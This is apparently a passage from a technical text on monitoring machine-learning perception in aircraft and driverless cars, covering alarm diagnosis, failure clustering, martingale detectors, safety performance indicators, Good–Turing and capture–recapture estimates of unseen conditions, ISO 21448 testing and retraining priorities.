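| Pass | Ordinary | Yes | Model error on a familiar input | See whether a retrained copy of the network makes the same error | 6% |
| Pass | High | No | Gap in the training data that the model handles, or a badly set monitor | Run the monitor on new images of the training runways | 13% |
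| Pass | High | Yes | Missing condition, harmful gap in the training data, or sensor fault | Compare the image with one from a second camera | 1% |
| Breach | Ordinary | No | Limit stricter than the model needs, or a faulty ODD sensor | Compare the reading with another source | 14% |
| Breach | Ordinary | Yes | Excluded condition that leaves the image looking normal, such as a steep descent | See whether errors increase further beyond the limit | 2% |
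| Breach | High | No | Excluded condition that the model tolerates | Compare its frequency with the safety argument | 4% |
| Breach | High | Yes | Excluded condition that harms the model | Do the same, and confirm that the guard discarded the answer | 1% |

Only the box monitor's alarms were much evidence that the network had made an error. The network was wrong on about 39% of the images that only the box monitor flagged, compared with 18% to 19% of those that only the ODD monitor or only the OOD monitor flagged.

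A pass may mean only that the monitor didn't measure the condition. The artificial fog in the runway experiment, for example, would have been in the "pass" rows, where an engineer might mistake it for a missing condition. The log should therefore allow a third verdict, "not measured". Even when a sensor measures the condition, the verdict can be uncertain. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors usually report only whether a constraint holds, although it may be unclear whether a scene counts as "rain" or "night".

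### From a pile of alarms to a named condition

A single alarm rarely settles the cause, so engineers look for alarm groups, sets of alarms that probably come from the same condition in the world. Suppose the runway finder's monitors flag 600 images in a month (the figures in this example are invented). The engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Remove duplicates. The 600 images come from only 80 approaches, so they count 80 alarms.
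2. Group the alarms by place, time, aircraft and image features. One airport has 24 of them in 400 landings, or 6%. All the other airports together have 56 in 7,600, or 0.7%. The 24 alarms involve 20 different aircraft, so a dirty lens is unlikely.
3. Compare the group with approaches to the same airport that raised no alarm.
4. Name the attribute, or combination of attributes, that differs.
5. Confirm it with a person or a second sensor.

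The comparison in step 3 might look like this:

| Approaches with an alarm | Sun low ahead | Sun elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wet runway | 18 of 40 (45%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| Dry runway | 3 of 100 (3%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

The approaches without alarms show that the combination of a low sun and a wet runway matters. An engineer who looked only at the 24 alarms might blame either one, since 21 had a low sun and 19 had a wet runway. Engineers could confirm the pattern by looking for glare in the images and checking the airport's records of standing water. They should also test it on later approaches, because if they compare 20 attributes at the 5% significance level, about one will seem to differ by chance.

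### Grouping images automatically

Software can do part of the sorting. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of grouping images that a network had misjudged. The tasks included detecting drowsy drivers and children left in cars. The best method used a general-purpose image network to extract features, compressed them to fewer dimensions, and looked for dense clusters.

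On average, 94.3% of the images in a group shared the same cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. The method also worked for causes that accounted for fewer than 10% of the failures. In an earlier user study by the same team, analysts could identify a group's cause from five random images. For example, a group might show child seats with a bag in them, which suggests collecting more such images or adding a radar sensor.

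These results probably overstate what engineers can expect in service, because the researchers created the failures themselves, with causes such as poor lighting or a misconfigured camera. The method also works only if engineers know which answers were wrong. A team without that information could group the alarms instead, but false alarms would then form groups too.

A robot can drop a pot and a bowl for the same reason, even though the two failures look different. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, therefore group failures by explanation instead of by visual similarity. A model that handles images and text suggests a cause for each failure, based on frames from before and after it. A language model then sorts the explanations into named groups, repeats this with differently worded instructions, and merges the results.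 It sets aside failures that fit no group, which may be new kinds of failure.

They tested the explanations on videos of robots doing kitchen tasks. According to a language model acting as judge, 76% of the explanations agreed with the experts' in 100 simulated videos, but only 57% did in 30 real ones. Agreement in simulation ranged from 10% to 76% across the five models they compared, so a better model may help a lot. Wrong explanations are especially dangerous here because several failures with the same plausible but false explanation will look like a genuine group.

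*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a check against this. The system proposes descriptions of difficult cases, such as "bicycle at night", and a model scores how well each object fits a description. The system keeps the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. On average, 73% of its ten highest-ranked results were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. But the system looks for the steepest increase in any stretch of the data, even one with as few as five objects, so some increases may be due to chance. The benchmark was also unusually clean, because the researchers had replaced the detectors' errors outside the chosen groups with correct answers.

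### Tracing a shift to particular features

When a change detector reports a shift across many inputs, engineers can ask which measurements contributed most. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) splits the size of a shift into parts, each linked to certain input variables:

$$\Delta^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat{\mu}_{Qj} - \mu_{Pj})^2$$

Here $\mu_{Pj}$ is the expected value of part $j$ on familiar data and $\hat{\mu}_{Qj}$ is its average on new data. If three parts differ by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the largest difference accounts for 82% of the total. When the familiar data were handwritten zeros and the new data were eights, the parts with the largest differences covered the middle of the image, where an eight has an extra stroke. The paper calls these results cues to the location of a shift, not causal explanations.

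Other methods answer slightly different questions:

- Which features changed? Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*, trained a network on many datasets to find the shifted features in a new one without further training.
- Which features does the model now use differently? *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calculates how much each feature contributed to each output, then trains a classifier to tell old contributions from new ones. This needs no correct answers.
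- Which features now have a different relation to the correct answer? *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for these, which matters when the inputs look the same as before.

A feature can also shift just because something that influences it has shifted. Suppose the runway images have an average brightness of 80 when the sun is low and 140 when it is high. If the share of low-sun flights rises from 20% to 50%, the overall average falls from 128 to 110. Brightness at each sun height is unchanged, so the cause is the flight schedule. If the average fell to 110 while the schedule stayed the same, the camera or its software would be a more likely cause.

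*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole system. Engineers draw a map of what influences what, then ask which subsystem the shift came from, which component in it changed, and, if none did, whether a known outside change explains the shift. The procedure can end in "cannot determine", which is useful because it stops engineers from assuming the environment changed just because they found no fault in the software. The paper includes worked scenarios but no evaluation, and the procedure's conclusions depend on the map being right.

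### Diagnostic martingales for robots

Another approach is to place change detectors at different points in a system and see which one responds first. Hindy, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline while taxiing. One detector monitored the images, and the other monitored a neural network's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline. A noisy camera should mainly change the images, while a new airport should also change the estimates because the aircraft moves differently on a different runway.

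Each detector has a small neural network that guesses which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can only be right half the time. The martingale starts at 1 and, after $n$ guesses with $S_n$ correct, equals

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{(0.5 + 0.5e)^n}$$

The detector multiplies its running value by about 1.46 after a correct guess and by 0.54 after a wrong one. It raises an alarm when the value reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct guesses. In the experiments, a noisy camera caused an alarm after 15 samples on average and a new airport after 22. A standard conformal martingale took 38 and 63 samples. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials without a change.

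How well the repair worked depended heavily on the diagnosis. The right repair was to replace the camera if it was noisy, or to retrain the network with extra weight on recent data if the airport was new. The wrong repair was to retrain for a noisy camera or replace the camera at a new airport. The table gives the average squared error of the network's estimates, which was 0.17 before the change.

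| Change | No repair | Wrong repair | Retraining with equal weights | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| New airport | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

In simulations of 1,000 steps with repeated changes, the aircraft never crashed when the martingales determined the repairs, but it crashed between 3.5 and 5.6 times on average when every repair was done on a fixed schedule.

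The diagnosis depends on which detector responds first, because both detectors eventually responded to both changes. In a further test, the image detector responded to camera noise after 16 samples and the estimate detector after 26. At the new airport, the estimate detector responded after 16 samples and the image detector after 23. The matching detector was first every time. When a third detector was added for changes in brightness, it responded first to those changes in 89% of trials. In the rest, the engineers would have suspected camera noise. They would also miss a change that has no detector of its own, or attribute it to one of the other causes.

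### How much several alarms prove

Bayes' theorem shows how quickly evidence for a lasting change can build up. Suppose engineers think there is a 2% chance that something about an airport has changed this month. They expect an alarm on 30% of approaches if it has and on 5% if it hasn't. Each alarm is then $0.30/0.05 = 6$ times as likely after a change. If $C$ means that the airport has changed, and the alarms are independent, then after $n$ alarms

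$$\frac{\Pr(C \mid \text{alarms})}{\Pr(\text{not } C \mid \text{alarms})} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 6^n$$

One alarm raises the probability of a change from 2% to 11%, and four in a row raise it to 96%. Each approach without an alarm multiplies the odds of a change by $0.70/0.95 \approx 0.74$, so four alarms in ten approaches give a probability of 81%.

But the four alarms may have come from one evening with unusual clouds. In the extreme case, an evening's conditions cause an alarm on every approach or on none. Four alarms from that evening are then no more evidence than one, and the probability of a change is 11% instead of 96%.

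Most cases are somewhere in between. If any two alarms have a correlation of $\rho$, a rough correction is to replace $n$ with an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

| Alarms in a row | Probability of a change if independent | With $\rho = 0.5$ | With $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 42% | 18% | 11% |
| 3 | 82% | 23% | 11% |
| 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% |
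| 10 | Over 99.9% | 35% | 11% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of alarms cannot exceed 2, so no number of alarms from that evening could raise the probability above 42%. An alarm on a different evening would be more informative. Alarms from different monitors can also be correlated, since blur can trigger both an OOD monitor and a box monitor. Hindy and colleagues leave combining correlated monitors to future work.

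The calculation also treats "changed" as a single possibility. Engineers can instead give each cause, such as a local change or a faulty camera, its own prior and its own probability of producing the observed alarms.

### Changing the written domain and the safety argument

Once the engineers have confirmed a cause, they need to find the claims that depended on the failed assumption. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the argument needs updating. How smoothly a car takes corners is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it. The rate of low-visibility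 breaches, with the threshold of 20 per 1,000 approaches from the register of assumptions, is an SPI if the safety case claims that poor visibility is rare.

An SPI can fail even when no single vehicle has a reason to stop. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may fall within that budget. If incidents are independent and occur at exactly the permitted rate, there is a 26% chance of at least two over that distance, but only a 2% chance of at least four. Only the fleet's combined record can show whether the rate is too high.

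*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of indicator. Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, such as collisions, and leading indicators count warning signs, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Lagging indicators alone don't satisfy UL 4600. Ratiu and colleagues call for a root-cause analysis of every violation, followed by changes to the safety case, the operation or the system. Changes to the operation range from lower speeds and geofences to grounding the fleet.

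In the glare example, suppose satellite tracks show that the network was wrong on 14 of the 40 approaches with a wet runway and low sun, and on 4 of the other 360. The engineers could exclude this combination from the written ODD. The error rate inside the domain would fall from 4.5% to 1.1%, but the runway finder would be unavailable for 10% of approaches to that airport. The safety case would need a new claim that the system can recognise the combination in time, and an SPI to test that claim. The 1.1% comes from the same data used to choose the exclusion, so the engineers should measure the error rate again on new approaches.

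If an alarm is caused by a gap in the training data, the operational design domain (ODD) can stay as it is, but the engineers must withdraw the claim that the 22 training runways represent the others until they have retrained and retested the network. If the cause is a dirty lens, they may need to revise the claim about maintenance intervals instead.

Some researchers want to update the safety case continuously. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) feeds the similarity between operational and training data into a network of linked probabilities, which recalculates the risk as conditions change. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, these are

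$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

A simulation tested the method on a detector of traffic cones. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half the nearby cones, and the software updates its confidence in the claim after every ten frames. Successes raise belief gradually, while failures also move some existing belief directly to disbelief, so confidence drops immediately and recovers slowly.

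The method assumes that successive windows of ten frames are independent, which is doubtful when they show the same construction site. If the method started with no evidence, ten windows without a failure would reduce the uncertainty to 2%, even if the car had driven past only one site. Herd and colleagues plan to model this correlation in future work. Until then, it would be safer to count each site once.

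An SPI can also stay within its threshold when the claim it monitors is false. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One meta-SPI counts losses that occurred when no lower-level SPI was violated. If a pilot had to abandon a landing because of the runway finder while every indicator was within its limits, the engineers would know that an indicator was missing or had the wrong threshold.

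## Estimating how much of the environment is still unseen

If a fleet of driverless cars goes a month without an alarm that reveals a new condition, the environment may now match the design, or the monitor may be unable to detect the remaining differences. The alarm log looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, engineers can use the pattern of what they have found to estimate how much they have missed, and they can check inputs that raised no alarm.

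### The chance that the next surprise is new

Call a confirmed difference between the environment and the design a surprise. Suppose engineers have confirmed 1,000 surprises and sorted them into kinds by cause, as they do when diagnosing alarms. Some kinds, such as flooded roads, came up dozens of times, but 12 kinds came up exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to use this number in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If $K_1$ is the number of kinds seen once among $n$ surprises, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is

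$$\hat{M} = \frac{K_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1000} = 1.2\%$$

This works because a surprise picked at random from the 1,000 has a 12 in 1,000 chance of being of a kind not found among the other 999. If the next surprise comes from the same source, it should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

By this estimate, about 1.2% of surprises would remain even if engineers perfectly fixed every kind they had found. If the 1,000 surprises took 50,000 hours of driving to collect, a new kind should appear about every 4,200 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet two or three new kinds a day.

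However, the 1.2% could be one fairly common kind of surprise or thousands of very rare ones, and the estimate doesn't show how dangerous they are. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the surprises. If they split flooded roads by depth and type of street, more kinds will appear only once. They should therefore decide on the sorting rules before they count.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about $0.62/n$. For 1,000 surprises, the typical error could therefore be as large as 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate, though it is usually much smaller when few kinds appear only once. The estimate can also be wrong by a large factor when the unseen share is tiny, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator avoids this for every distribution.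 Guaranteeing against such errors requires some assumption about what is still unseen, as does learning to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### A new city or season

The usual error bounds for Good–Turing, such as those in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assume that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. If the 1,000 surprises came from Phoenix in summer, the 1.2% applies only to those conditions. If the company expands and 30% of surprises come from a snowy city where one in five is of a new kind, the overall chance of a new kind rises to $0.7 \times 1.2\% + 0.3 \times 20\% \approx 6.8\%$. Engineers can't predict this rise from the old log, so they need separate estimates for each city and season.

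In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that every update to the car's software and every change in its operating environment may invalidate earlier experience.

Surprises that arrive together cause a less obvious error. If six cars meet the same unusual parade, the log contains six surprises of one new kind. That kind is then not counted among those seen only once, so the estimate is too low. Counting the parade as one surprise avoids this.

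### The rule of three for events never observed

Sometimes the question is about a specific event that hasn't happened. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. This is the rule of three. If a fleet drives 30,000 hours without failing to yield to an ambulance, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one failure per 10,000 hours. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day could still have nearly one a day.

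Engineers can also use the rule to check a Good–Turing estimate. If they decide in advance to examine the next 300 surprises, and all of them are of known kinds, the chance that a surprise is of a new kind is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

But the rule applies only to failures that the monitor would have detected. If the monitor detects a share $d$ of the failures, the bound becomes $3/(nd)$. For example, if it detects one failure in five, 30,000 hours without a detected failure are compatible with a failure every 2,000 hours. The hours place no limit on the failure rate if the monitor detects no failures.

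### Koopman's heavy tail

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman argues that finding and fixing surprises one at a time may barely improve safety. He compares two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. In each world, the car drives a billion test miles and engineers fix everything they find. The rows for kinds of surprise seen once and for the Good–Turing estimate are calculated from Koopman's figures.

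| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of any one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found in testing | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate | Nearly 0% | About 99% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

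With 100,000 kinds, a thousand successful repairs improve the rate by only 1%. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that the rare kinds are so numerous that together they account for much of the risk.

The argument holds only if the real world resembles the right-hand column. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and later supported the idea in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* by pointing to combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should treat a stop sign on a fixed pole differently from one held by a construction worker, although signs, poles and people are all in the training data. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations. Most of these won't require a different response, so the number of combinations makes a heavy tail plausible but doesn't show how heavy it is.

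Data on driving scenarios are also skewed. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), 15 of 175 observed classes accounted for about 75% of 113,767 segments of simulated driving. But the other 160 classes averaged about 180 segments each. The classes came from a predefined scheme applied to a simulator, so the data can't reveal rare conditions that nobody included.

Koopman's argument also assumes that driving reveals each kind of event only as often as it occurs, which is hard to dispute for ordinary road testing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer that uses 100 million miles of recorded driving to run 10 billion miles of simulation. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings, and replaying them more often won't add it. Engineers can invent scenarios,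 but only ones they think of. A large fleet would eventually encounter more kinds of event, but if there were 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, it would have to drive about 230 billion miles to encounter 90% of them.

The weakest assumption is that each repair fixes exactly one kind of surprise. Retraining on glare from wet roads might also help with glare from snow or glass. If each repair in the right-hand column also fixed 49 related kinds, without overlap, the thousand repairs would remove about half the surprises. But Koopman notes that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it targets, and he suspects that this is harder to correct in systems that learn the whole driving task at once.

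### Replies to the heavy-tail argument

One reply is to learn from near misses, which are more common than accidents. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) suggests that developers could respond to unusual situations and near misses before a similar case causes a loss. This works well if the same kinds of surprise recur. Suppose one surprise in 100 causes harm. With 100 kinds, engineers will usually see a harmless example of each before a harmful one. With 100,000 kinds, a billion miles would produce roughly ten harmful surprises, nearly all of kinds that had never appeared. Learning from near misses would then help only if the fixes also covered related kinds. Koopman and colleagues add that the argument must allow for correlated surprises, since a storm could affect hundreds of cars before anyone had repaired the first failure.

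Another reply is that a car doesn't need to recognise each kind if it can detect that something is wrong and respond safely. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls for this ability. Robotaxi companies partly rely on it when their cars request help from remote staff, but Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may not send a request.

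In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee of Bosch recommend preventing some surprises by restricting the operational design domain (ODD). They doubt that safeguards built into the car can cope well with conditions missing from its designers' model of the world. They prefer observation in the field followed by updates, but a heavy tail would slow that process.

These replies reduce the risk but don't show which kind of environment a fleet operates in. The fleet's log can help determine that. Repairs aimed at single kinds of surprise will achieve little if most confirmed surprises are still of kinds seen only once after years of driving. If nearly all are repeats, such repairs could achieve a lot, at least for surprises that the monitor can detect.

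### Auditing inputs that raised no alarm

Good–Turing uses only the surprises that somebody found, so it can't correct for those that the monitor misses. A random audit can correct for them because reviewers also examine inputs that the monitor passed.

Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips in a month. The monitor flags 500, and reviewers confirm surprises on 200 of them. They then check 1,000 random trips from the other 99,500 and find surprises on four. That is 0.4%, which suggests about 398 missed trips in total. The monitor's estimated miss rate is

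$$\frac{398}{200 + 398} \approx 67\%$$

Four surprises are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 35% to 84%. Even if reviewers had found no surprises in 1,000 trips, by the rule of three the monitor could still have missed surprises in up to 0.3% of trips. That is about 300 trips, or 60% of all the trips with surprises. Reviewers would need to check about 1,500 trips without finding a surprise to be 95% confident that the monitor had caught at least half.

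*TriDrive* (2026), a study of driver monitoring, shows how uncertain such audits can be. It used labelled samples of time when the system gave no warning to estimate how often one would have been justified. The estimate was 191 moments per hour for manual driving (interval 0 to 518) and 3,083 with driving automation engaged (interval 0 to 7,550). The samples came from a dense time grid on which one episode could fill many rows, so these figures don't count separate missed events. Auditing whole trips, as in the example above, avoids most of this problem.

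Reviewers can make an audit more efficient by checking a larger share of the trips with hard braking or human takeovers, as long as they weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Some ordinary trips must stay in the sample, or the audit will miss surprises that cause neither. Reviewers also overlook some surprises, and if they recognise only half of those they see in unflagged trips, the true number of trips the monitor missed is about twice the estimate.

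### Capture–recapture with two monitors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Engineers can treat two monitors as the two catches. If monitor A finds $n_A$ surprises, monitor B finds $n_B$, and both find $n_{AB}$ of the same ones, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}}$$

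Suppose monitor A finds 60 surprises and monitor B finds 50, with 30 found by both. B found half of A's surprises, so it probably finds about half of all surprises, which puts the total at about 100. Together the monitors found 80, so about 20 remain unseen.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates conflict deaths in Gaza, sets out the classical assumptions. The population must stay the same between catches, every member must be equally easy to catch, the catches must be independent, and record matching must be free of errors.

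Monitors often violate the middle two. Suppose there are another 100 surprises in thin haze that neither monitor can detect. A still finds 60 and B finds 50, and both find 30 of the same ones. The estimate therefore remains 100 although the true total is 200, and no one could detect the error from the monitors' records.

The estimate can be far too low even when each monitor has some chance of catching every surprise. Suppose 100 surprises are easy, so that each monitor independently catches 90% of them, and 100 are hard, so that each catches 10%. Each monitor finds 100 in total, and they share 82. The estimate is 122 instead of 200, because the large overlap among easy surprises makes both monitors seem more thorough than they are. If the monitors tend to catch different surprises, the estimate is too high.

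Two monitors that use the same camera, or features from the same network, are therefore a poor choice. An image monitor and a check of how the car moved are more likely to fail independently, although fog could still affect both. Adding more monitors may not solve the problem. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) adapted capture–recapture to internet mapping, where the computers' observations of connections weren't independent. Its simple method, based on pairs of computers, worked better than more complex methods that combined all of them.

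A better solution is to replace the second monitor with a random audit. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a study of disease registries, explains that randomly sampling the whole population ensures the independence the method needs. The haze would then appear in the audit as often as it occurs on the road, if the reviewers can recognise it.

### Unknown scenarios under ISO 21448

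The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), requires developers to consider what they haven't yet found. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification is incomplete or a component doesn't perform well enough. For example, an emergency braking system might work as built and still mistake a shadow for a pedestrian.

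The standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly. For unknown ones, they must show through statistical testing that the risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

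An annex to the standard gives an example of such a test. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain its formula for the distance a vehicle must drive without the hazardous event:

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

Here $A$ is the highest acceptable rate of harm and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance that an unsafe system passes. With $\alpha = 5\%$, this is the rule of three. If the limit is one harmful event per 100 million kilometres, an emergency braking system must drive 300 million kilometres without braking unnecessarily. If it brakes unnecessarily once, it fails the test, and the developers can't simply extend it. A plan that allowed one event from the start would need about 474 million kilometres.

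Developers can shorten the test by accounting for the fact that most unnecessary braking does no harm. If one such event in 100 causes an injury, the limit for unnecessary braking is 100 times higher and the test distance falls to 3 million kilometres. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) criticises how the standard's example makes this adjustment. The one-in-100 figure may depend on the system, since a car that tends to take busy motorways will more often have another vehicle close behind. The example also considers only one hazardous behaviour. If three behaviours can cause the same injury and each just meets the limit, the total risk may be three times too high. More fundamentally, the paper points out that the standard's binding clauses let developers assess all risks qualitatively, so they can comply without any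 such calculation.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) examine how complete a set of recorded scenarios is. They sort motorway recordings into categories, add a hypothetical unseen category with a chosen frequency, and simulate how many scenarios it takes to observe every category. At 95% confidence, it takes about 3,000 independent scenarios to observe one category that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and about 7,600 to observe all of 100 such categories. Finer categories therefore need more data. The method doesn't show whether categories rarer than the chosen frequency exist, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

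*Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) estimated that inD, a public dataset of traffic at German intersections, was 81.52% complete. The calculation described each scenario only by road users' speeds as they entered and left it, so a dataset could count as complete even if it contained no pedestrians in yellow raincoats, for example.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it. One is to test redundant parts of a system separately. Like capture–recapture, this method assumes independence and can mislead when that assumption is wrong. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 scenarios and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. If a shared weakness makes them fail together once in 10,000, the rate is about 100 times higher.

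The standard also requires monitoring after release, which can include checking the earlier risk estimate. If developers predicted one new kind of hazardous surprise per million hours, then confirm three in the fleet's first 500,000 hours, they should revise the estimate, even if none of the three caused an accident.

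## Turning monitor output into retraining priorities

After engineers trace a group of alarms to its cause, they must decide how to respond. They can retrain the model, but that takes labels, computing time and testing, and it does little for a problem like a dirty lens. A team may also have more confirmed findings than it can act on, so it needs a way to rank them.

### Matching the response to the cause

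The main choices are to retrain the model, collect more data, narrow the operational design domain (ODD), repair a sensor, adjust the monitor, or wait.

| Confirmed finding | First response | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault, such as a dirty lens | Clean or repair the sensor | If some dirt is unavoidable between cleanings |
| Excluded condition that is more common than assumed | Keep the guard on and revise the safety argument | If the developer wants to bring the condition into the ODD |
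| Harmful condition missing from the written ODD | Narrow the ODD | When there is enough data to teach the model the condition |
| Gap in the training data | Collect and label examples | As soon as the examples are ready, if the model makes errors there |
| Model error on familiar inputs | Check the labels and the training set-up | After correcting them, since more of the same data may not help |
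| Badly set monitor | Adjust the monitor | No need |
| Short-lived condition, such as a street festival | Wait, and keep the recordings | If the condition returns |

Engineers can narrow the operating domain while they prepare to retrain. A robotaxi company whose cars misread construction closures could exclude construction zones at once, collect examples for two months, retrain the model, and lift the restriction once the model passes tests. Narrowing the domain works quickly, but the company loses business for as long as the restriction lasts.

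If the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, engineers have to relabel or remove the affected training data before adding new data. For example, when a city changes the meaning of a road marking, the old training images of it have the wrong labels. Adding new images without fixing the old ones would give the training set conflicting labels for the same marking.

A team that chooses to wait should decide in advance what will end the wait. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a deployed system for auditing delivery records that automatically groups similar errors and starts a revision once a group reaches five cases. A fixed count is reasonable if all errors are about equally serious. It would be a poor rule for a car, because one near-collision with a pedestrian can justify immediate action, while five clumsy parking attempts may not.

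### A priority score

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, suggests choosing what to collect next by the expected improvement per unit of cost. For an alarm group, engineers can split that quantity into parts that they can estimate separately:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{f \times e \times h \times r}{c}$$

Here $f$ is how often the system meets the condition, $e$ is the chance of an error each time, $h$ is the average harm per error, $r$ is the share of those errors that retraining would remove, and $c$ is the cost of collecting data, labelling it, retraining and testing.

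Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has three alarm groups. The figures are invented, and each alarm represents a separate encounter.

| | Low-sun glare | Construction closures | Dirty lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per month ($f$) | 6,000 | 150 | 2,000 |
| Chance of error ($e$) | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Errors per month | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Harm per error ($h$) | $500 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Share retraining would remove ($r$) | 50% | 60% | 5% |
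| Cost of retraining ($c$) | $100,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Priority | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Construction closures come first for retraining, even though glare triggers the most alarms and dirty lenses cause the most errors. Their score of 0.60 means that each dollar spent prevents 60 cents of harm a month, so retraining for closures recovers its cost in less than two months. Retraining for glare would take nearly seven.

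Engineers can use the same formula to score other responses by changing $r$ and $c$. If cleaning jets for the cameras would cost $60,000 and remove 90% of the dirty-lens errors, they would score 1.5. That makes the jets the best use of money, even though dirty lenses are the lowest priority for retraining.

Costs can also overlap. Suppose $60,000 of the glare cost is for a training run and tests that the team will carry out for construction closures anyway. Adding glare to that round then costs only $40,000, which raises its score to about 0.38.

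### How far to trust the score

The inputs are often rough estimates. If the 20% error rate for closures comes from six errors in 30 labelled cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%, and the score could range from about 0.2 to 1.2. Even the low end is above the score for glare, so labelling more cases probably wouldn't change the order.

The share that retraining would remove is harder to estimate. Engineers can run a small trial by training on half the labelled closures and testing on the rest. *Physical AI* notes that engineers can only approximate the benefit before training. It recommends judging a selection method afterwards by retraining on the chosen data and comparing the result with that of a reasonable alternative given the same budget.

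An alarm count depends on the monitor's detection rate as well as the environment. If the monitor detects 90% of encounters with glare but only 30% of construction closures, the cars actually meet about 6,700 cases of glare and 500 closures a month. The score for closures would then rise to 2.0, assuming undetected closures cause errors as often as detected ones. A random audit of trips without alarms can supply the detection rates.

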